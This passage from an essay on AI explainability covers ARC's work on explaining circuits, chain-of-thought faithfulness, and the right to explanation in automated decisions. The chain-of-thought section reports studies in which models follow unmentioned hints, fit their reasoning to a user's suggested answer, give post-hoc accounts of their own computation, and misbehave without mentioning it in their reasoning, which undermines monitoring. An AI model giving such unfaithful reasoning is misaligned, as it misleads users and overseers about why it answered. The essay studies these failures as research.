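The principle is too vague to test, so ARC looked for a precise version about circuits that turn strings of 3*n* bits into strings of 3*n* bits and are *reversible*, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Suppose that whenever the input to such a circuit ends in *n* zeros, the output does not. If the circuit behaved randomly, this would be extraordinarily unlikely. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros.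 We would therefore expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason and that we can state it briefly. More exactly, there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit and a fairly short piece of advice, such that

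- for every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept it;
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as the explanation. If we changed 99 per cent to 100, the program would never accept a circuit that lacked the property, so the advice would be a proof. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim in computer science that most experts think is false. So ARC's conjecture could be true even if many of these coincidences have no short proof.

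The drawback is that the program sometimes accepts a circuit that lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest with no discernible pattern, in a way that doesn't depend on the first *n*. Then only the last 2*n* bits matter. With *n* = 10, there are 1,024 ways for these 20 bits to end in ten zeros, and each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none of them does is about 37 per cent, which is no longer outrageous. The program therefore has to accept "it leaves the first *n* bits alone" as a sufficient reason, even though most circuits like this lack the property. The advice gives a reason why the property *might* hold, much as the premises of a statistical explanation can leave its conclusion well short of certain.

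It took ARC three attempts to state the conjecture. The first was about circuits that always output 1. It failed partly because many random circuits do that anyway, and partly because the program could try a few inputs without using the advice. The second was about circuits that never output a string of zeros. Trying a few inputs was no longer enough, but many random circuits still had the property anyway.

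The current version of the conjecture may have flaws too. ARC admits that it could be true for an unsatisfying reason, for instance if the advice helped the program without describing anything we would recognise as structure. Its truth would then not show that coincidences have explanations. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense.

Gowers's principle rests largely on experience, and not all of that experience supports it. The four colour theorem was proved fifty years ago, but Seymour is still looking for the reason it is true. There may be a reason that nobody has found, but a believer in the principle could say that about any apparent counterexample.

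### Estimating without sampling

The easiest way to estimate how often a network makes mistakes is to try it on random inputs. This gives good grounds for believing the estimate, but it doesn't explain why the network makes those mistakes. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The algorithm must be *mechanistic*, a term ARC has no formal definition for, but which roughly means that the algorithm deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

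The two kinds of estimate can differ greatly. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the algorithm then runs the network on 100 of its million possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. ARC says the mechanistic algorithm should estimate 100 in a million, or 0.0001, because it has found no structural reason to expect the same from the other inputs. This is absurd as a guide to what to believe, and makes sense only if we want the estimate to include nothing that the explanation hasn't accounted for. In this case, the grounds for believing something lead to a different number from the reasons why it is so.

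An explanation could satisfy ARC's first version of the conjecture by just giving the average, so the current version requires it to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network. Another difficulty is that training may have tried many networks and picked one that behaves unusually by luck. The only explanation is then that the network is a lucky one, and the algorithm has to accept this without checking it. ARC accepts this, although it is odd to rely on an explanation that nobody can check.

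Mechanistic estimates could be most useful for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see it happen once. If we understood the network well enough to know that the conditions are independent, we could estimate each probability from about a million inputs and multiply them.

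In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) show that, for one kind of network, the average output can be estimated more efficiently than by sampling. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, alternates between adding up weighted activations and applying a simple function such as max(0, *z*) to each result. If *z* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of max(0, *z*) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If we estimated it by averaging over 10,000 random values of *z*, we would typically be off by about 0.006.

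In later layers, the activations no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the method tracks their means, how they vary together, and further quantities that measure how far they depart from a bell curve. It calculates these for each layer from the layer before. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and certain simple functions, this takes less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the target error is small enough.

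On networks of width 256, their best methods did about 1,000 times better than sampling when there were two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better when there were four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse. They also estimated the chance of rare outputs, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Their typical error was under 30 per cent for events with a chance of about 1 in 570,000, which a sample of that size would almost certainly miss.

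These results are impressive, but the networks were untrained, with random weights. The method assumes that a network has no hidden structure, which works well here because these networks have none. It uses no explanation beyond the weights, so the results don't show whether we can find explanations of trained networks. Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key challenge, and expect that we would need a record of the training to find the structure in them.

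Progress on trained networks has been slower. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a collection of tiny trained networks, including some that find the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers, and it errs about once in 13,000 tries. ARC could explain this error rate with about 40 bits of surprise, more than half of which came from two pairs of quantities in the network being almost exactly equal. ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters.

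The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC found that several of its neurons keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest when one recent number is left out. It used this idea to build a similar network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one, or use what it knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC had explained quite a lot by the usual standards of interpretability, but by its own standard it hadn't explained why the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time.

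An explanation may also be hard to find even if it exists. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of the Game of Life, in which simple rules determine whether cells on a grid live or die. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining some regularity on the grid may involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. So we can't make the search easier by assuming that explanations are smaller than the things they explain.

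Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes its work in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but he sees a less than even chance that finding a network's explanation is not much harder than training the network. Mathematicians have usually been able to explain by hand the patterns they found by hand. Training now finds far more complicated patterns automatically, and he hopes a similar automatic search could also find their explanations.

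## Is a model's written reasoning an explanation of its answer?

Language models can write out reasons of their own. If we ask one for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres, it will typically write something like this before it answers:

```
1. The perimeter is the sum of the three sides.
2. By Pythagoras' theorem, c² = 5² + 12² = 169.
3. So c = 13.
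4. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.
```

This is a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. It looks like a sequence of justifications and is far easier to read than a record of the network's arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that such reasoning is often a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

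We can ask whether the steps *support* the answer, whether they *produced* it, and whether reading them helps us *predict* what the model will do with other questions. The four steps above support the answer 30, so anyone who follows them has good reason to believe it. But checking the algebra doesn't show whether the steps produced the answer, which depends on what happened inside the network.

They could have produced it. A language model reads its own earlier words each time it adds a new one, so the 13 is part of its input by the time it writes 30. But the original question is still part of its input too, which leaves two possible routes:

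```
question -> written steps -> answer
question -> answer
```

The second route goes through the network's activations and does not appear in the written reasoning. The model might reach its answer by either route or by both.

### Carrying the one

Sometimes a model gives its reasons only after it has answered. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

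Barez and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues that traced how the network reached its answer. Some features estimated the total at about 92. Others worked like a memorised table of single-digit sums, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network combined these results to get 95, without carrying a digit.

The model's account misdescribes how it computed 95, even though the account is a valid derivation and would convince anyone who doubted the sum. We can even use the same method to predict what the model will probably answer to 47 + 38.

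An intervention could distinguish the two methods. Suppose we altered the features for final digits so that they behaved as if the numbers ended in 1 and 2. Somebody using the school method would have nothing to carry and would get 83. The model's method should give 93, the number nearest 92 that ends in 3. Lindsey and colleagues did a similar experiment with a citation in which the same "6 plus 9" feature helped the model complete the year. When they replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

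The mismatch is less surprising given how the model learned each skill. It learned to add by developing whatever internal method got sums right, but it learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the one. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method. A model's method can also be very unlike ours. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that they add by manipulating the helix.

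Claude wrote this explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer needs a different kind of test.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. They put examples in the prompt and reordered the options so that the correct answer to every example had the same letter, such as B. The models then often chose B for the new question. When B was wrong, they still wrote detailed reasoning in favour of it, without ever mentioning the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks.

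The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this design tests whether the question affects the answer *only* through the written steps, and shows that it does not. That result is important, but the steps might still have had some effect on the answer.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on newer models with extra training in reasoning. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or what looks like leaked code for marking the test. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Barez and colleagues report that it did so on average about 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Training the models to make better use of their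 reasoning raised these rates a little, but they soon levelled off.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a higher figure for R1, which described the influence of a cue in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. The difference between 39 and 59 per cent suggests that neither figure is a fixed property of the model. The results depend on the hints and on who judges whether the reasoning has acknowledged them. When researchers later had two language models judge the same transcripts, the older model found much less acknowledgement than the newer one.

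Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether the hint is right. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This may be partly because a model given a helpful hint often solves the problem by itself and so has no influence to report, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. A later test of thirty models left out questions that a model sometimes got right without the hint. The median gap in acknowledgement rates between incorrect and correct hints shrank from 34 percentage points to 19, but every model still had a gap.

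Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. Suppose a model answers yes when we ask whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when we swap the rivers. At least one of its arguments must be wrong, and a tendency to say yes might have produced both answers.

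A hint can also shape the reasoning a model writes. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply 5 by a cosine that it couldn't calculate. The user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, so the answer was 5 × 0.8 = 4. The researchers looked inside the network and found that the model had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get the cosine it needed. When they changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to match.

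This has the same fault as deriving the flagpole's height from its shadow. The written argument derives the answer from the cosine, when in fact the answer influenced the value given for the cosine. With an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the same model did calculate the root and reached the same result whatever the user suggested. So we can't classify a model as faithful or unfaithful across all problems.

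### Learning from the wrong maze

It is hard to check every step of a long argument in ordinary English. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training small language models on mazes, where a program can check each step.

Each maze was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and the model had to give a path from the start to the goal. Before the path, most of the models learned to write a log of a search by A\*, a standard algorithm. A\* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

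*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is an estimate of how many remain. Here *h* is the number of moves there would be if there were no walls. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the neighbouring cell (1, 4) has *g* = 1 and *h* = 1 + 1 = 2, so the log says `create 1 4 c1 c2`.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on correct logs. For others, they shuffled the logs, so that each maze came with a record of a search through a different maze, followed by the correct path through the original maze. They trained one model on paths alone. Each model's training set had 500,000 examples, and the table shows their results on new mazes of the same type.

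| Type of maze | Logs used in training | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | From a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |
| Cave-like | From the same maze | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Cave-like | From a different maze | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on irrelevant logs did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, and much better on the cave-like mazes. Their logs never supported their answers, because the searches in them didn't fit the mazes.

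Even the models trained only on correct logs sometimes produced an invalid log and then a correct path. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised accuracy on the cave-like mazes from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but lowered the share of correct answers with valid logs from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, argues that this is unsurprising because most training of this kind rewards the solution regardless of the steps.

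The figures for valid logs slightly understate how accurate the logs are. One mistake makes a whole log invalid, so an invalid log may still be a nearly perfect record of a search. On the longest mazes in another experiment, only 51.8 per cent of correct paths came with a valid log, but those logs should contain 800 to 900 operations. If a model got each operation right 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, a log of 850 operations would be valid only about 43 per cent of the time.

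This doesn't help explain the success of the irrelevant logs. Valmeekam and colleagues think the logs' consistency explains it, because accuracy fell when they shuffled only some of the logs and recovered when they shuffled nearly all of them. Extra words may also help by giving the network more computation before it answers. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could write meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, although some of those models needed special training to benefit.

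The maze models are tiny and learned only mazes, whereas a large language model has learned what words usually mean and has seen many correct arguments. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after training a larger, general-purpose model on the same task. These results show that a model can benefit from writing steps that don't justify its answer, so better answers aren't evidence that the steps are sound. They don't show that the reasoning a model writes about a medical case has no bearing on its diagnosis.

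### The case against treating it as an explanation

Barez and colleagues require three things of a chain of thought:

- its steps must be sound by the standards of the subject, such as logic or law;
- the conclusion must causally depend on the steps;
- the steps must disclose all the relevant causes of the conclusion.

They call reasoning faithful only if it meets all three requirements. This is stricter than the usual sense of the word, in which faithful reasoning can still be incorrect, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out.

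Written reasoning often fails at least one of these requirements, and we can't tell from reading it whether it has. So a chain of thought isn't enough to interpret a model unless we can check it some other way. Barez and colleagues think many researchers overlook this. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way of interpreting models, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

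Besides the hint experiments, they cite cases in which a model makes a mistake in its reasoning and corrects it without saying so. In the triangle problem, it might write that the longest side is 16 and then add 13 to the other two sides. If it had followed its written steps, it would have answered 33 rather than 30, so something other than those steps must have contributed to the answer.

Barez and colleagues also suggest a reason to expect such failures. A network does many things at once and may reach one conclusion by several routes. A written argument has to present its steps one at a time, so at best it describes one of those routes. For example, if we delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, the model may still answer 12. They conclude that in this case it wasn't relying on the step.

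That conclusion doesn't follow because, as they mention themselves, when researchers disable one route through a network, another can take over. The deleted step may have produced the answer in the original run, with a backup, like the atom bomb in Scriven's example, taking over only once the step was gone. The requirement that the conclusion depend on each step has the same weakness if we test it by reversing a step and checking whether the answer changes. A changed answer is good evidence that the step mattered, but an unchanged one may only mean that there was a backup.

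Requiring the steps to disclose *all* the relevant causes also seems too strict, though Barez and colleagues allow that incomplete reasoning can still give some insight. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiments count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any short account of a network must leave out most of what happened. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often with a larger reasoning budget.

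Lewis would be sympathetic, since he thinks we can explain a crash by mentioning only the ice. But in these experiments, the model would have given a different answer without the hint, so the hint is what we most need to know about if we ask why the model chose A rather than its original answer. Leaving it out can also mislead, because a reader who knows about the hint may infer from the omission that it played no part, as Bob did about Charlie's birthday. Lewis's point about omitting causes also doesn't apply to the cosine, which the model invented.

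### When the model needs the steps

Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. The hint experiments are more like the first problem, because a network can detect a hint and copy it without writing anything down. A comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* raises this objection to the experiments and argues that cases where the reasoning is too long for the model to do without writing are more important.

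*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises some evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that written reasoning is informative when a task needs it, and Scott Emmons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year. Chen, Crosier Samuel and Weninger followed up the work by Emmons and colleagues with science questions. They again found a large gap between how often models used simple incorrect hints and how often their written reasoning mentioned them, but not for hints that took several steps to use.

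This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chains of thought are always made up afterwards. But a model can need to write something without needing it to be true. The maze models did much better after training with logs, even logs that had nothing to do with the maze. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions a proposal to regard a chain of thought as part of the model's computation, stored outside the network, rather than as a message to anyone. On this view, the model might need the words even if they don't mean the same thing to it as they do to us.

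We can test whether a model uses its written steps by changing one and seeing whether the answer changes as the step's meaning would lead us to expect. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends a test of this kind. In the triangle problem, we could change the longest side from 13 to 14. If the model is using that line as a reader would, it should now answer 31. A row of dots could not pass this test, because the dots have no meaning to change. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly inserts errors into reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, and finds that the causal role of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task.

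Some parts of a chain of reasoning may also explain the model's answer while others don't. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses a model's activations to estimate when it settles on its answer, and compares this with when the answer appears in the text. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two times often differed. In the most common mismatch, the model had already settled on its answer but kept writing as if it were still working it out. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that steps written after the model has settled on its answer have little effect on that answer.

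These steps are like the working that a student adds to an exam paper after seeing the answer. They may support the conclusion well, but they come too late to have produced it. Earlier steps in the same chain may have been essential. The method can miss an answer that the network stores in an unexpected form, and the nine models were much smaller than the leading ones. Still, it seems better to ask which steps produced an answer than whether the whole chain did.

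### Predicting what the model will do

We might not care how a model reached its answer if its explanation tells us how it will behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this by having one model answer a question and explain its answer, for example by predicting heart disease for a patient and citing his age and blood pressure. A second model then guesses what the first would predict for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The more the explanation improves the guesses, the higher it scores. The score is adjusted to stay useful as models become more capable, and the similar patients come from real data rather than artificial changes to the first case.

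Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. This is stronger evidence than a convincing explanation would be, because an explanation unconnected with the model's behaviour wouldn't help anybody guess its next answer, however good it sounded. The paper also reports that models benefit from knowing things about themselves that an outside observer can't find out.

An explanation that helps another model may not help a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore asks both human users and language models to predict a model's answers before and after seeing its explanations, and treats the result as a measure of how *useful* the explanations are.

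Claude's explanation "I carried the one" seems useful for predicting its sums but not faithful to how it computes them. The difference matters when the method fails. If Claude's rough estimate of a total were ten too low, its answer would probably also be off by ten, and someone looking for a mistake in the carrying wouldn't find the cause.

A faithful explanation also doesn't always help us predict a model's later answers. If a model's written reasoning accurately describes an answer as a guess, we learn how the model reached that answer but not what it will guess next time.

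### Reporting an injected thought

The carrying explanation could have come from anyone who knows arithmetic. To show that a model can report on itself, we need a fact about its internal state that it couldn't have worked out from the text. Researchers at Anthropic created such facts by adding the activation pattern for a known concept, such as bread, to a network while it was processing something unrelated. They then asked the model whether it noticed anything.

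*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes detect and correctly name a concept that researchers have injected into their activations. Some models could also tell their own words from words someone else had inserted, using a record of what they had intended to write. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best among the models tested, but the paper calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

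A model that always claimed to notice something would appear to detect every injection, so the test needs controls. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the prompt states that half of the trials will involve no injection. The scoring also separates noticing that something is unusual from naming the right word.

Models may have more of this ability than their answers suggest. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when the model was asked whether a concept had been injected, its most likely answer was "no", even when one had been. But its intermediate layers showed signs of detection, and with better prompts its accuracy rose to up to 84 per cent.

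These experiments show that a report can depend on an internal state in the right way. But noticing a concept is much easier than explaining an answer. A person may know that he is thinking about bread without knowing why, or recognise his grandmother's face without knowing how. Claude might likewise detect an injected "9 plus 9" feature and still wrongly write that it got its answer by carrying the one.

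### What developers can rely on

Anthropic concluded from its hint experiments that monitoring a model's written reasoning could become a workable way to catch safety problems only if the reasoning becomes more faithful, researchers find evidence that it is more faithful in realistic situations, or some other safeguard covers the cases where it is unfaithful. Experiments have also shown that models can misbehave without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

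Since then, Anthropic has had trouble measuring faithfulness. It has said in its model reports that some newer models seldom use the hints, which made its old tests uninformative and left it without a good replacement. Researchers who repeated the experiment in 2026 think Anthropic overstated this. They found that newer Claude models follow incorrect hints less often than older ones, but that all thirty models they tested still follow some. Several of OpenAI's newest models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them.

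Many of the newest models show only a summary of their written reasoning, which further complicates that comparison. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, the model may have left it out of its reasoning, or it may have been lost in the summary. Anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer faces the same problem.

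## Does a person affected by a decision need an explanation or a justification?

When a bank refuses someone a loan and she asks why, she may want an explanation, which tells her what led the bank to refuse her, or a justification, which shows that refusing her was right. If she asked why the bank believed she would default, she would instead be asking for evidence. The bank could have good evidence that she would default and still be wrong to act on it, for example if that evidence depended on her religion.

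Philosophers distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the difference with John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood because he knows the service will test it. He could have gone to his doctor, but he couldn't be bothered. His reasons explain why he gave blood but don't justify it, because he put other people at risk when a safer test was available.

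A decision can also have a justification without an explanation. French universities used to hold lotteries when too many equally good students applied for a course, according to Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. If a lottery is truly random, nothing explains why one student won a place and another didn't. The university could still try to justify the result by pointing out that they had equal claims and equal chances. (France's highest administrative court objected that the lotteries had no legal basis, so this wasn't enough for the law.)

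A decision often has both an explanation and a justification, and they differ. Babic and colleagues imagine a judge deciding whether "navigable waters" in an American statute includes wetlands. Her wish to protect wetlands may explain why she rules that it does, but that wish doesn't affect whether her arguments about the statute are good.

### Trusting a model that nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues use this distinction to defend some models that nobody can explain. Their argument goes roughly like this:

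1. We can trust a system without understanding how it works, and understanding it may not make us trust it.
2. An explanation of a decision should give the reasons that produced it, which current methods can't do for opaque models.
3. Whether a decision is morally acceptable depends on whether there are good reasons for it, and these needn't be the reasons that produced it.
4. People can find good reasons for the decisions of an opaque model.
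5. So if a model is reliable and justifiable, we can trust it even if we can't explain it.

Their abstract leaves out "reliable", but the argument depends on it, because a hospital could have an excellent policy for allocating kidneys and a model that applies it badly.

They support the first premise with the example of paracetamol, which people trust because of clinical trials and regulators, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. They also imagine a simple program that allocates organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Understanding this program would make us trust it less.

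But the sports car example seems to support their opponents' view. We would be right to distrust the program, and we would know this only because we understood it. If it were opaque, we might never notice the penalty in its results, since few patients drive red sports cars.

For the third premise, they point to American appeal judges, who usually consider whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and don't try to find out what actually led to her decision. Babic and colleagues admit that a bribe would be an exception, but they treat it as an extreme case. The exception still shows that what produced a decision can matter. We would want a new trial if the judge had been bribed, even if her verdict was right and her opinion was flawless.

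The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Suppose a model puts Tom, a patient, low on the waiting list for a kidney. To justify his position, we could compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected survival with those of other patients. Babic and colleagues add that we might insist that his race play no part, whatever the consequences. But Tom's position could be defensible on medical grounds even if the model had used his race. To rule out that it had, we would have to know what the model relied on, which is part of an explanation.

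They also consider whether a random draw could justify a very unequal queue. In their example, 50 older White patients in poor health are ahead of 50 healthy young Black patients. A fair draw would put all the White patients first about once in 10²⁹ tries. Anyone who defended the queue this way would have to convince us that a fair draw took place, which is a claim about what produced the queue.

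So the argument works best for justifications that depend only on outcomes. A justification that appeals to a fair procedure needs at least a partial explanation to support it.

### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Other defenders of opaque models argue that accuracy is what matters, because more accurate systems lead to better decisions. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) replies that people usually make the final decision, and they may use an accurate system badly. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own. With advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate, they were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, because they usually ignored it when it disagreed with them. Professional recruiters had the opposite problem. Those with a system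 that was 85 per cent accurate put in less effort and did worse than those with one that was 75 per cent accurate.

This shows that accuracy isn't enough, but not that explanations would help. In most experiments, showing people feature scores or counterfactual explanations made little difference. Buijsman suggests that these methods didn't explain the systems, since people who saw them were no better at predicting what the systems would do. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have had better results, though he admits that the evidence is limited.

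Buijsman's other arguments concern the person affected. If she knows what data the bank used, she can correct a mistake about her income. But she might accept all the data and object to what the bank inferred from them, in which case she needs to know the bank's reasoning. Buijsman also draws on philosophers who think that people need explanations to plan their lives and to hold the powerful to account, even if the outcomes would be the same without explanations.

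He thinks that somebody must be able to explain the *decision*, which may be possible even if nobody can explain the model, so he doesn't conclude that we should stop using opaque models for important decisions. For example, a health insurer could let a model approve the claims it scores highly and send the rest to an employee, who examines them without the model's help. Anyone whose claim fails can then ask the employee why. Similarly, a model could suggest which tests a doctor should run for sepsis, and the doctor could use the results to explain the diagnosis without having to explain why the model suggested those tests.

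This is a good solution when people can make the final decision well on their own. It is less useful when the model is valuable because it notices things that people miss, since the employee's decision may then be easier to explain but worse.

Buijsman agrees with Babic and colleagues that we can use a model nobody can explain, but they disagree about the reasons we should give people. The insurer's employee gives the reasons that led her to reject the claim, whereas Babic and colleagues would accept good reasons that somebody thought of afterwards.

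### What would the right be a right to?

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) points out that showing explanations would be good is not enough to establish a right to them. The benefits must also outweigh the burden on those who have to provide them. It is also unclear what the right would cover. If someone asks why a bank refused them, "An opaque system made the decision" is an answer of a sort, but an obviously inadequate one.

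Taylor thinks an explanation should identify something that made a difference to the decision, in enough detail for the person's purpose. Suppose a bank tells a mortgage applicant that it would have accepted her if her loan history had been longer. This may be enough if she wants to know what to change. If she wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly, she also has to find out why loan history matters. A long history might indicate that people use credit responsibly, or only that they are well off.

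Taylor argues that in such cases the applicant needs to know the motivation and justification for using loan history, and a computer program has neither. Asking it for its reasons would be like asking a cloud why it rained. It may also be impossible to find out what made a difference in a complicated system, and full disclosure would require far more openness than anyone demanded of bank managers. She recommends judging systems by their outcomes instead, for example by whether they consistently favour the rich.

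The comparison with the cloud fits the program but not the bank, which chose to use the program and decided what it should predict. Taylor accepts that a program may reflect the reasons of the company that uses it, but replies that companies often keep their reasons secret. That seems to be a reason to make companies disclose more, not to stop asking for their reasons. This applicant also couldn't learn how to get a mortgage from figures showing that the bank treats rich and poor alike. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect people's autonomy.

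Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, think that people should get both an explanation and a justification. An institution should state the values and aims behind its system and provide records that show whether the system follows them. If it claims that the system ignores race, a person who receives a decision that looks racially biased should be able to trigger a review. They also want justifications to include arguments against the system. They drafted a sheet for a program that an Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers, and it gives arguments on both sides of whether a wrong rating could harm people.

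### Reasons that people accept

Whether a justification is good is different from whether it satisfies the person who hears it. Tajouri and colleagues combine the two more than most. They draw on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, for whom an argument succeeds by winning the agreement of its audience, and on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who connected rationality with impartial discussion and the search for the best argument. They distinguish four ways of explaining or justifying a decision:

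- *technical*, which appeals to the scientific basis of the system;
- *norm-oriented*, which appeals to laws or moral standards;
- *expressive*, which appeals to motives and values;
- *communicative*, in which the two sides exchange arguments.

The same material can be used to explain a decision or to justify it. A norm-oriented explanation states which norms the designers actually followed, whereas a norm-oriented justification can cite a norm that nobody had in mind, as long as the system complies with it.

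Tajouri and colleagues apply this to Parcoursup, the French system that replaced the one with the lotteries in 2018. It uses a standard method for matching applicants with courses, and leads to about 23,000 appeals a year to the regional authorities. Its designers can explain the method and argue that it is legal, but many rejected students don't dispute that. They think that good students deserve to study what they like where they like, so the official justification rests on a norm that doesn't answer their complaint. They would like to argue their case with somebody at the university, but staff there usually have no time.

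Discussion would probably help, but agreement can't make a decision right. A student might reject a fair decision because she wanted the place, and an applicant might accept an unfair one because the university presented it charmingly. Tajouri and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring that the recipient be able to endorse the reasons through reasoned deliberation. They also recognise that a justification can hide the truth. In their example, an employer automatically rejects applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood, claiming to support the local economy while really using addresses to keep out poorer or ethnic minority candidates.

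People sometimes accept reasons that add no information. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues reported a study in which an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the experimenter had five pages, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the experimenter said they were in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed when the only reason was "because I have to make copies", which everyone at a photocopier could say. With twenty pages, 24 per cent agreed whether they heard that reason or none, compared with 42 per cent when the experimenter said they were in a rush.

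The groups in the photocopier study were small, and someone denied a mortgage has more at stake than someone waiting to copy twenty pages, so she may look harder at the reason she is given. However, Malin Eiband and colleagues reported in 2019 that explanations with no real content could produce about as much trust in an automated system as real ones. So a person's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that it explains the decision.

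### Defending a racist model

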